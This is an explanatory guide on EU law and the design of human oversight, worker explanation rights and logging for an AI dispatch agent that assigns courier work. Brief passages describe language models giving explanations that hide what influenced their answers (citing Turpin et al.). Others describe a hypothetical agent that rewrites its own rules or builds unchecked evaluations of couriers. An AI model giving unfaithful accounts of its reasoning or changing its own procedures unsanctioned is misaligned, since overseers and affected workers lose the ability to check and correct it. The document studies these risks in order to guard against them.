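| What the person oversees | The system while it runs | One decision | The system, its individual decisions and their effects |
| Qualifications | Competence, training, authority, support | Authority and competence to change the decision | Competence, training, authority to override |
| Information | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output | All relevant data | Enough to explain the facts and reasons |
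| Number of staff | No express rule | No express rule | "Sufficient" |
| Protection from reprisals | None | None | Yes |
| Regular evaluation | Monitoring during use | No express rule | At least every two years |

ETUC's *Interpreting the Platform Work Directive* (2026), a manual for unions, reports that the Commission's expert group reads the directive's general oversight duty as "human-on-the-loop". This means that people monitor the system and step in where necessary, whereas under "human-in-the-loop" a person controls every decision. The reading is sensible, since nobody could approve every decision, but a company should not apply it to Article 22 of the GDPR or to the directive's separate rule on suspensions. A manager's power to stop an assignment does not make the assignment the manager's decision, so it remains solely automated under Article 22, and the company still needs one of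 that article's exceptions. Monitoring does not satisfy the suspension rule either, because that rule requires a person to take the decision.

### The arithmetic of review

How much a person can check depends on the number of cases and the time each one takes.

| What the person checks | Cases | Time per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 5,000 a day | 30 seconds | About 42 hours a day |
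| Lateness flags | 60 a day | 2 minutes | 2 hours a day |
| Proposed suspensions | 4 a week | 45 minutes | 3 hours a week |

Checking every assignment would take more than seven full-time posts and bring little benefit. In 30 seconds, a dispatcher can see on a map that the chosen courier is close by, but not that a nearer courier lost the job because of a wrong lateness flag. Deliveries would also wait for approval at the busiest hour, when dispatchers are most inclined to approve assignments without checking them.

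Two minutes is enough to compare a lateness flag with the courier's route and see whether the depot handed over the parcel late. Under the previous section, the company could skip this check and investigate late arrivals only when a manager considers a warning. That would protect couriers from unfair warnings, but the agent also uses punctuality to decide who gets deliveries. A courier can therefore lose work the next morning because of a wrong flag, weeks before anyone considers a warning. Preventing that is worth two hours a day, provided no flag counts until someone has checked it.

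Forty-five minutes per suspension should be enough to read the records, telephone the courier and write down the reasons. This takes three hours a week, so the company has no good reason to rush.

That leaves the assignments. The expert group suggests representative sampling for the regular evaluation, and the same method works from day to day. Checking 50 randomly chosen assignments a day, at two minutes each, takes an hour and forty minutes. If 1% of assignments are wrong, a week's sample of 350 has a 97% chance of containing at least one mistake. If 0.1% are wrong, even a month's sample has only a 78% chance. Sampling can reveal a fault, but it corrects almost none of the individual mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, the agent makes 50 wrong assignments a day, and the sample would catch one every other day on average.

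Random sampling also misses harm that builds up slowly, because each decision to give a delivery to someone else may look reasonable on its own. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the ten people whose offers fell most that week would find the courier who has had no work since Tuesday. Including the flags and suspensions, the whole programme takes about 30 hours a week, compared with nearly 300 for approving every assignment.

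### Approval, monitoring or sampling

The company can have a person review the agent's actions before, during or after they happen. Checking a sample afterwards suits courier assignments, because one mistake costs a few euros and the main risk is a pattern of mistakes. Live monitoring suits mistakes that show quickly and that someone can still undo, such as sending six couriers to the same street. Both methods depend on someone being able to correct the result; otherwise, the company can use them only to work out how much compensation it owes.

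Irreversible actions therefore need approval before the agent takes them. If the agent closes a courier's account on Friday evening, the courier loses the weekend's earnings even if a manager reopens it on Monday. A message accusing somebody of theft can't be taken back once it has been read. Where there are too many such actions to approve, the company should change the actions rather than approve them faster. The agent can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, archive a record instead of deleting it, or tell a courier that it will cancel their shift in an hour unless they object. These changes let people stop or undo some actions, but a human must still decide where the law requires it.

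*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes weaknesses in human approval but does not test them on data. A group of agents can generate more requests than people can properly review, and a reviewer with too much context to read in too little time may approve requests without scrutiny. The paper also points out that the steps leading to a request may already contain the violation. In the first section's example, the agent gave a courier extra deliveries after a colleague's bicycle chain snapped, and then flagged him for arriving late twice. A manager who sees only "two flags" will probably approve the warning. The approval screen therefore has to show what the agent did earlier, including how it contributed to the lateness.

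Kaptein and colleagues conclude that approval is one step a governing policy can use, and that the harder part is deciding when to ask for it and what to show the approver. The dispatch agent's vendor can write the policy as fixed rules outside the language model, so that the agent cannot send a suspension without a manager's approval, whatever its reasoning.

The stop button needs similar thought. If the agent froze, couriers would stand in the street with parcels and no addresses. A safe state would let them finish the deliveries they have, block all new warnings and flags, and hand over the queue. The agent makes about six assignments a minute over a 14-hour day, so if each took a dispatcher 30 seconds, the depot would immediately need three dispatchers, which it probably doesn't have. A simple rule that offers each job to the nearest available courier could take over instead. Without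 such a fallback, managers will hesitate to use the button.

### How well people correct automated advice

Experiments give little reason to trust a reviewer who merely looks at an AI system's answer, since a wrong answer can mislead even specialists who examine the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

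In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. Combining the two improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better. A manager is unlikely to estimate arrival times better than the software, but can find out that a courier was late because a customer collapsed at the door, which is not in the data.

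Unlike some studies, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. This should not reassure the delivery company much, because a manager who trusts the agent as they would trust an experienced colleague will still approve most of its mistakes.

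Explanations may not prevent overreliance on AI, although they are the usual remedy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, warns that they can even cause it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a study with 199 participants, found that making people think before accepting the AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing its suggestion, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a vendor that asks its customers which screen they prefer may well build the wrong one.

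None of the participants was a manager judging someone they knew, and none did the task every day for a year. Familiarity could make a manager more or less careful. Still, the direction of the evidence is clear enough for the company to assume that an ordinary approval screen will let many bad proposals through.

### How readily people approve agents' requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before it runs commands or edits files. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

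Those users seem to have moved from approval to monitoring, which may be reasonable for them because they see the code, know what they wanted and suffer the consequences of a mistake. The depot manager sees a proposal about somebody else, who would be the one harmed. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless, but it leaves little room for catching errors. If 10 of the 200 suspensions the agent proposes in a year are wrong, a manager who rejects 7% of all proposals without looking at them would, on average, stop fewer than one of the ten.

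The most reliable way to get human attention is to ask for it less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its agent to a closed part of the computer, where it could work freely, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The dispatch agent could similarly work without asking anyone within firm limits, such as a maximum number of deliveries per hour and no cancellations within two hours of a shift.

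### One specification for all three laws

Taking the strictest rule from each law, and adding what the experiments suggest, gives a specification that the delivery company can write into its procedures and its contract with the vendor:

1. The company names its overseers and gives them paid hours for the work, about 30 a week at first, with somebody on call whenever the agent is running.
2. Overseers may reject, change or reverse any action without asking a superior or the vendor. They can pause one function, such as lateness flags, or stop the whole agent.
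3. Their training covers the agent's known errors and includes practice on cases where it is wrong.
4. For a reserved decision, the screen first shows the evidence, including the agent's own earlier actions. The manager notes a provisional view, and only then sees the recommendation.
5. The manager hears the courier before deciding and may use facts that the agent does not have.
6. No target applies to the number of cases or the rate of approval.
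7. The company may not punish anyone for overriding the agent, even if the override turns out to be a mistake made in good faith.
8. Someone regularly tests whether the reviewers catch errors.
9. At least every two years, the company evaluates the agent's effects on pay, workload and equal treatment, and changes or withdraws it if it finds a high risk of discrimination or that the agent infringed people's rights.

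The furniture maker could adopt this list unchanged for its warehouse. The seventh point would go beyond its legal duties, because only platforms have to protect their overseers from reprisals. It should protect them anyway, since supervisors who fear for their jobs cannot freely use their authority. The delivery company would go beyond the law on the ninth point if it invited the self-employed couriers' representatives to the evaluation. According to ETUC, the directive gives only employed workers' representatives a role in it.

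Companies are most likely to leave out the eighth point. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Under the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight is effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but it cannot show that anyone would press it at the right moment, which is what counts under this definition.

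The company can easily test how well reviewers check lateness flags by adding two invented flags that it knows are wrong to the 60 real ones each day and counting how many the reviewers reject. After a month, they will have seen about 60 invented flags. If they rejected 45, their true rate of catching wrong flags is probably between 64% and 86%, which is precise enough to show whether they are checking flags or approving them automatically. Suspensions are too rare for this test, so the company would have to use training cases instead. It must also keep the invented flags out of the couriers' records.

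A program that scores each manager's catch rate on such a test monitors employee performance, so it needs the same legal checks as the agent and could count as a high-risk system. The company should report results for the team as a whole and use them to improve the screen and the workload. Using them to discipline a slow reviewer would also be hard to reconcile with the directive's protection.

### Does the overseer end up taking the blame?

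Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law at Leiden University, doubts that putting a person in the loop makes decisions safer by itself. She is mainly concerned with public authorities. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her argument that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure. In the delivery company, if the depot manager signed a suspension based on wrong records and the courier sued, people would ask why the manager had not noticed the errors.

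Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, like the front of a car in a crash, absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Ben Green argues that requiring oversight also lends legitimacy to flawed software. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works before adopting it.

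The AI Act, the GDPR and the directive put the duties and the fines on companies, and the depot manager, as overseer, has no role of their own under any of them. An employer can still discipline the manager or name them in a letter to the works council, and outside platform work no EU rule specifically protects overseers from that.

Another reply is that the law never makes the person the only safeguard. Article 14 treats oversight as a measure against the risks that remain after the vendor has met the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Fink likewise argues, as Leiden University reports, that adding a person is no excuse for weakening the other safeguards. Until December 2027, however, the other requirements do not apply to employment uses, so the manager may be nearly the only safeguard.

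The most persuasive reply is that removing the human overseer would leave the courier worse off, and Fink does not propose it. She distinguishes between roles aimed at the output, the process and accountability. People are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can give the person affected a hearing, a role she calls the "ear". That division fits the experiments. The depot manager should hear the courier and judge whether a suspension is fair, while the vendor's tests, the daily sample and fixed limits in the software should deal with accuracy.

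The company should also put the division of responsibility in writing. If the manager followed the procedure and the screen did not show the error, the company is responsible for it. A manager who skipped the call to the courier should still be accountable for that.

An EDPS example reported by Simmons & Simmons shows why formal authority is not enough. Advisers were authorised to override a system's classifications, but excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so, and disciplining them would not have fixed those problems.

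### What a worker can ask for

The courier or employee on the other side has three partly overlapping rights.

| Right | When it applies | What the company owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The system took or supported the decision | Explanation, contact person and review; written reasons for serious decisions | Two weeks for the reply to a review request |
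| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Meaningful information on the logic; usually a human review and a hearing | Normally one month |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The company relied on a high-risk system for a decision with a significant adverse effect | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated |

For couriers, the directive is the strongest of the three. It covers decisions that a person took with the agent's support, and a representative can ask for the review on the courier's behalf. The reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which rules out a standard letter stating that the company has checked the decision and stands by it. A useful reply sets out the facts, what the agent proposed, what the reviewer looked at and how the courier can take the matter further.

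The company should have a different person carry out the review, because a manager who rereads their own decision ten days later will rarely change it. The directive does not require this. If couriers contested half of the 200 suspensions a year, reviewing those 100 cases at 45 minutes each would take a second manager 75 hours. A small firm could borrow someone from another depot.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explanations and trade secrets

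In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a company must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and it cited trade secrecy.

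The court held that the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests at stake and decides what she may see. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are involved.

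For example, a courier could be told that the agent counted three late arrivals in October and would not have proposed a suspension for two. To say this truthfully, the vendor must be able to rerun the case with changed data, which is easy for a fixed scoring rule and hard for a language model. A language model can also write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the result. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports that two models steered towards wrong answers often justified them without mentioning the influence. The vendor should therefore let the language model read messages and draft replies, but use explicit rules for lateness scores and suspension proposals. Explicit rules are less flexible, but they give the company an explanation it can defend.

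If the delivery company has negotiated a sensible contract, the vendor cannot refuse to cooperate by calling its method secret. As the controller, the company has to produce the information, and it can do so only if the vendor has agreed to disclose it to authorities and courts. The directive also requires the platform to tell couriers the main parameters of its automated decisions, and their relative importance, before anything goes wrong. Under the directive, national courts must be able to order the platform to disclose confidential evidence.

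The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines distinguish a general explanation of how the process works from a specific explanation of the individual's case, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. The company can write the general explanation once for all 500 people, but it has to prepare a new specific one for each case.

### Article 86 and the decision a person really took

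Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations, but only where other EU law does not already give them that right. An AlgoSoc contribution argues that this right is overshadowed by its GDPR equivalent and may have limited practical effect. This is largely correct for couriers, because the Platform Work Directive already covers them.

The argument is less convincing for the warehouse. When the agent proposes taking an employee off the weekend rota and a supervisor properly reviews the proposal before agreeing, the decision is no longer solely automated. The employee's claim to an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment therefore weakens as the supervisor's involvement grows. Article 86 of the AI Act still covers the decision, because it applies to decisions that the employer takes "on the basis of the output".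 Without Article 86, an employer with good oversight would owe its staff less of an explanation than one that lets the software decide.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) insists that an explanation must give people the information they need to challenge a decision effectively. For the rota, that means telling the employee which records the agent used and what the supervisor added, since "the system assisted your manager" gives them nothing to dispute.

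It is unclear whether employees can use Article 86 yet. The final text of the 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The exemption for systems sold before December 2027 may also cover the agent. An employer could therefore reasonably argue that it has no obligations under Article 86 yet.

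The furniture maker would gain little by testing that argument in court. Its supervisor already has to write down the reasons for the decision for the oversight to count as meaningful, and sending the employee a copy takes a few minutes. The company could adopt the directive's two-week deadline, so that the vendor needs only one process for couriers and warehouse staff.

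## Deciding what to log, who may read it and how long to keep it

A manager who gives a courier written reasons for a suspension needs a record of what the agent did and which data it used. EU law will require such logs from December 2027. But a log of who received which delivery, when and why also records 500 people's working days in detail, and data-protection authorities have fined employers millions of euros for keeping such records.

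### Why an agent needs a fuller record

Conventional dispatch software follows fixed steps, so an engineer can usually explain a result from the code and the input. An agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task, so only a record made at the time shows which steps it took. Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

Some violations also show up only in a sequence of actions. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, reading a database is harmless, but emailing an outsider straight afterwards may leak data. The dispatch agent's log likewise has to connect the snapped bicycle chain, the extra deliveries given to a colleague and the colleague's two lateness flags. If each assignment takes six steps, the log gains 30,000 records a day. If it stored every input in full, it would contain the couriers' messages and movements.

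Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the identifiers and saved content that let someone trace an error may themselves amount to surveillance. They doubt that engineering alone can resolve it, since somebody has to weigh accountability against privacy. The AEPD says logs allow audits and deter abuse, but become "hyper-surveillance" when they hold more about users than privacy and security require. Yet it also lists control over the employees who use the agent as a reason for traceability.

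The depot manager is one of those employees. If the log shows that the manager approved a suspension nine seconds after opening it, the company has important evidence about its oversight, but it has also measured how the manager works.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it requires of the records | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | The system records events automatically; vendor and employer keep the logs they control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
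| GDPR | Only the personal data the purpose needs, with proof of compliance | No longer than the purpose needs |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | The product records relevant internal activity, such as access to data, with an opt-out for the user | No period |
| Platform Work Directive | Enough information to explain decisions and evaluate their effects; no data on mood or private conversations | No period |
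| Rules on confidential communications | No monitoring of other people's messages without their consent | No period |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Respect for private life and correspondence at work | No period |
| National employment law | Often agreement or consultation before monitoring starts | Time limits for claims, from weeks to years |

The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) ties the AI Act's logs to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Because explaining decisions to workers is not one of these purposes, a log can satisfy the AI Act and still not help a courier find out why she received no work.

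The duty to keep logs falls on whoever controls them. The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) sets this duty for the vendor, and Article 26(6), which the European Commission reproduces, sets it for the employer. The dispatch agent runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor holds nearly all the logs. The delivery company can get them through the export right in its contract. Without access, it might have no logs to keep under the AI Act, but it would still have to explain suspensions under the GDPR and the directive.

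### Six months or "no longer than necessary"

The GDPR doesn't set a retention period in months. The better view is that the AI Act's six-month rule creates a legal obligation, which the GDPR accepts as a ground for keeping data, and that only a limit more specific than the GDPR's general principle of limited storage shortens the period. An employer could argue that this principle already counts as a law that provides otherwise, and delete every log after a few weeks. But almost any log about workers contains personal data, so that reading would leave very little of the six-month rule. No court has settled this, because the duty to keep logs does not yet apply to employers.

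The AI Act's logging obligation doesn't justify logging everything. Article 2(7), as amended in 2026 (EUR-Lex), leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive intact, apart from special rules on bias detection and regulatory test environments. The Act sets a minimum retention period but specifies little about what logs must contain, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The vendor can therefore mostly avoid a conflict with data-protection law by designing the system to record little about each person and keep those records for six months.

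The AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months does not start until 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that keeps logs that long needs another justification, such as its duty to explain decisions to couriers or a legitimate interest in finding faults, and should be ready to delete them sooner if that justification runs out.

When the contract ends, the vendor, as a processor, must delete or return the personal data, while Article 19 will require it to keep its logs for six months. The GDPR makes an exception where EU or national law requires storage, so the vendor may keep the logs for that time, but it has no reason to keep the key that links them to names.

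### Opt-outs and private messages

The Cyber Resilience Act lets users opt out of logging, but the AI Act does not. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't define "user", so the term might cover a courier who has the app on her phone as well as the company that bought the app. The vendor can avoid a conflict between the two acts by keeping separate logs. The security log covers logins and changes to the app, and a courier may switch off the part on her phone. The log of the agent's decisions runs on the server for a different legal purpose, and nobody can switch it off. Merging the logs would bring no legal advantage, because the 2026 amendment treats high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not its logging requirements.

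Messages are harder to decide on, and the leading judgment is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), from the European Court of Human Rights. Bărbulescu set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer monitored it for just over a week in 2007, printed 45 pages of messages, including some to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for private use of company resources. The court's Grand Chamber held by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

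National courts should now ask whether the employer announced the monitoring in advance, how far it went, what legitimate reason justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what consequences the employee suffered, and which safeguards applied. Reading messages needs a stronger reason than recording that someone sent them.

The company can apply that last distinction to the log. When a courier reports a broken chain, the log entry needs the category "equipment failure" and a reference to the message. The text can stay in the messaging system, where the company can delete it sooner. Chats between couriers should never reach the log, since the agent is not allowed to read them. The conflict remains for messages that mix work and private matters, because the agent has to read the whole text to find the part about work.

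### National limits and long claim periods

Vendors cannot solve every conflict through product design. They have to build the log, but an employer may not be allowed to switch it on until workers' representatives have agreed. Italian law requires an agreement with those representatives, or permission from the labour inspectorate, for equipment that can monitor staff remotely, with an exception for the tools people use to do their work. In 2024 the Italian data-protection authority advised employers that they could generally keep email metadata, such as sender and time, for no more than 21 days without that agreement or permission. A year later it fined the Lombardy region €50,000 over email metadata kept for 90 days and browsing logs kept for a year. An agent that copies the sender, time and subject of each email into its own log could run into the same limit. In Germany the works council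 has a say over monitoring tools (see the section on consulting workers).

Some claim periods are a reason to keep logs for more than six months. A German employee has only three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, but a French employee usually has twelve months to contest a dismissal, three years to claim unpaid wages and five to claim discrimination. If the company deletes its logs after six months, it might lose evidence it needs to defend itself, and the employee might lose evidence of unequal treatment.

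The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but not keep everything in case somebody sues. One compromise would be for the company to keep five years of files on proposed suspensions, about 1,000 in total, and delete the assignment records, which would number about nine million over the same period. It would then lose some evidence of slow discrimination in the distribution of work, which statistics can only partly replace. The company has to accept some risk whether it keeps the assignment records or deletes them.

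### What authorities have punished

| Employer | Authority and year | Fine | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H&M, German service centre | Hamburg, 2020 | €35.3m | Notes on employees' illnesses, families and beliefs, some readable by up to 50 managers |
| Deliveroo Italy | Garante, 2021 | €2.5m | Riders' location recorded every 12 seconds; customer-care conversations stored |
| Amazon France Logistique | CNIL, France, 2023 | €32m | Detailed scanner data on each warehouse worker, kept for 31 days |
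| Foodinho (Glovo), Italy | Garante, 2024 | €5m | Riders' location tracked even with the app in the background |
| A French property company | CNIL, 2024 | €40,000 | Software that measured inactivity and took screenshots |

These are the amounts the authorities first imposed, and Amazon challenged its fine in France's highest administrative court. The authorities objected to how detailed the records were about each person, who could see them, and what the workers knew, but not to keeping records as such.

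The Amazon decision concerns the situation closest to the dispatch agent's. The warehouse scanners recorded when a worker put items away too fast, paused for more than ten minutes, or stopped for one to ten minutes. The CNIL found it excessive to keep all these indicators for every worker for 31 days, because supervisors could manage the work with live data and weekly totals. Employers may find that decision hard to reconcile with the AI Act's six-month retention period for logs.

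The two can fit together if the six-month log differs from the scanner file. Amazon's supervisors could look up a named person's pace. A log that uses codes instead of names, and that no supervisor can search by person, serves a different purpose and intrudes much less. A data-protection authority might still disagree, particularly if the log contains every position and pause, so the company should leave those out. If the dispatch agent's app recorded locations every 12 seconds, an eight-hour shift would produce 2,400 points per person, and six months would produce more than 200 million for the whole workforce.

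### The draft logging standard

A vendor looking for an official list of events to record will find only a draft standard, *prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards body CEN. It went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026 and is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027, about five months after the end-of-2026 target for the AI Act's standards and six months before the duties begin. The Commission still has to cite it after publication. The January 2026 working version also covered transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues, but the May draft covers only logging.

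The draft European standard builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which had reached its final draft by June. The international standard describes common capabilities and an information model for recording events, for use with a risk-management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that it supplies the technical foundation and the European standard links it to the AI Act. A vendor that starts now would do best to build on the international standard, which is nearer completion.

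CEN's draft requires the vendor to choose which events to log based on the dangerous situations it has identified, and to keep reviewing that choice. The draft also covers storage, protection and privacy, and groups events by the purposes in Article 12. Two of its provisions matter a good deal for the dispatch agent.

An "event" includes an expected change that does not happen. A log of assignments alone would omit a courier who received no offers all evening, so the agent also needs to record that she received none.

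The draft also requires that, if a harm is irreversible, logs be kept until someone can identify it and trace its cause. Because the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, a vendor could read this as a duty to keep assignment logs for years in case discrimination comes to light. That would put the standard in conflict with the GDPR. Regular statistics that reveal a pattern of discrimination while the detailed logs still exist would shorten the time the logs need to be kept.

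The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as an account that lets an authority or the vendor verify that the system worked as assessed. That definition leaves out workers, so the vendor must add the fields that explain a decision to the person it affected.

### A log for the dispatch agent

Six months of assignments produce about 900,000 records, plus about 11,000 lateness flags and 100 proposed suspensions. In the design below, each decision has one log entry, with the agent's steps attached in the same coded form.

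| Field | Purpose | Form | Readers | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and entry number | Puts steps in order | Exact | Vendor's engineers; reviewers of a case | Six months |
| Agent, model and rule version | Shows whether an update changed behaviour | Plain, no personal data | Same, and the works council | When support for the product ends |
| Action and tool used | Shows what the agent did | Code from a fixed list | Vendor's engineers; reviewers of a case | Six months |
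| Worker | Links the steps that affect one person | Random code; the company holds the key | Key: two named employees outside the depot | Six months, key entry included |
| Criteria and their values | Explains the choice | Distance to the nearest 100 metres, open deliveries, punctuality band | Reviewers of a case | Six months |
| Offers missed | Finds people who get no work | Daily count per worker code | Overseers, as a list of codes | Six months |
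| Message that triggered the action | Shows why the agent acted | Category and reference, no text | Reviewers of a case | Entry: six months; text: one month |
| Human step | Shows that oversight took place | Role, time and result, no name | Overseers, as team totals; reviewers of a case | Six months |
| Errors, stops and overrides | Finds malfunctions | Plain, with worker codes | Vendor's engineers; overseers | Six months |

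Codes reduce the risk but don't remove it. Coded data remain personal data as long as the company can reverse the code, and often someone could identify a person without the key. In a small depot, for example, everyone knows who rides on Sunday nights. Deleting the key alone is therefore not enough, and the company has to delete the whole entry after six months, including the copies in backups.

The log is only one of several records, and the company should not let them merge:

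| Record | Contents | Readers | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The fields above | As above | Six months |
| Performance record | Lateness flags that a person has checked | Depot manager and the worker concerned | Two months |
| Case files | Evidence and reasons for suspensions, warnings and refused payments | Decision-maker and reviewer | End of the national claim period |
| Security record | Logins, changes to accounts and software | IT security staff | Six months |
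| Pay and working time | Hours, deliveries, pay | Payroll and the worker concerned | National rules |
| Statistics | Totals by depot and group, no codes | Management and workers' representatives | After two evaluations, or about four years |

The two-month period for lateness flags comes from French law, under which an employer generally cannot start disciplinary proceedings more than two months after learning of the misconduct, so an older flag has little lawful use in discipline. It stays in the action log for another four months as evidence of what the agent produced, but the manager can no longer look it up and the agent can no longer count it when assigning deliveries. If a reviewer withdraws a flag, it disappears from the performance record at once, but the log keeps the original entry alongside the correction so that the history accurately shows the agent's mistake.

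Employers must measure working time, and they need a record for it that is separate from the action log. In 2019, in a case that the Spanish union CCOO brought against Deutsche Bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that employers need an objective, reliable and accessible system for recording daily hours. An employer that used the action log for this would have to open it to payroll and keep parts of it for longer.

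The company should delete expired log entries automatically every night and make exceptions only for a named case. If a courier contests a warning, for example, the company copies the relevant entries into the case file and lets the rest expire. An authority can also order a company to preserve evidence, and the 2026 amendment expressly gives the AI Office that power for agents it supervises.

The vendor should also get the model company to agree in writing not to keep the couriers' messages. The AEPD warns that a language model used for several purposes receives prompts about all of them and becomes a central store of personal information, often on another company's servers. It recommends that a shared model like this log only the source and type of each request, while the controller keeps the content in a separate log for each purpose.

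### Who may read the log, and what a courier can ask for

Jenkins and colleagues suggest testing a log by whether developers, deployers, regulators, affected people and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. A vendor's engineer checking whether last week's update made the agent assign too many deliveries per hour doesn't need couriers' names. A manager reviewing a courier's suspension needs only that courier's history. The software should therefore require a case number for any search by person and record who searched. Market surveillance authorities will be able to demand the logs from the vendor.

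Couriers and employees can ask for their own data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The company can't refuse on the ground that the log contains only codes, because the company holds the key. In a 2023 Austrian case, *F.F.* (C-487/21), the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of their data. A raw export full of codes would fail that test, and a courier who works every day could have about 1,800 assignments in six months. The vendor should therefore build a report that turns entries into sentences, such as "On 3 October at 18:40 the agent gave this delivery to another courier, who was 400 metres closer." The report should leave out the other courier's name.

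The names of the people who read the log are usually left out of the answer to an access request too. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a man who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his customer data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and only with regard for the employees' own rights. A courier can therefore learn when and why her file was opened, for example to check a lateness flag, and a bare list of log-in times is not enough.

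The company need not keep data merely to answer possible future requests. But it may not delete the record of who received the data much earlier than the data without a good reason. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch rule that kept information on recipients for only one year, while the underlying data were kept much longer. It found that the rule did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would have been an excessive burden. If a suspension file is kept for five years, the list of those who received it should be kept for about as long.

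The Platform Work Directive also gives couriers the right to take the data their work generates, including ratings, to another platform. Disclosure in a lawsuit follows separate rules, which the section on compensation covers.

### What the agent remembers

An agent also stores information to use again. The AEPD calls this working memory and distinguishes it from the logs that people use to control the system. The agent keeps this information in files or databases, and the language model is normally not retrained on it, so erasure is feasible unless the vendor has also used the data for training.

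The AEPD describes three kinds of long-term memory, and each can create a hidden personnel file. Semantic memory holds facts, such as that a courier can't work on Thursdays because her son has therapy. The agent needs to know that she is unavailable on Thursdays, but it should never store the reason, which is health data about a child. Episodic memory holds past events, from which the agent might conclude that a certain courier is slow on hills. That amounts to a performance evaluation that no manager has checked. Procedural memory holds rules for doing the job, and some agents rewrite these rules themselves. If the agent taught itself to start by calling the couriers who never refuse, it would have changed how the company distributes work without anyone deciding to.

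The Spanish guide recommends dividing the memory by purpose, by case and by user, and catalogued contents that people can search, correct and erase. For the dispatch agent that could mean:

| Compartment | Example | Erased |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | Depot opening hours; maximum deliveries per hour | When the rule changes |
| One purpose, such as shift planning | Courier unavailable on Thursdays | When the courier says so or leaves |
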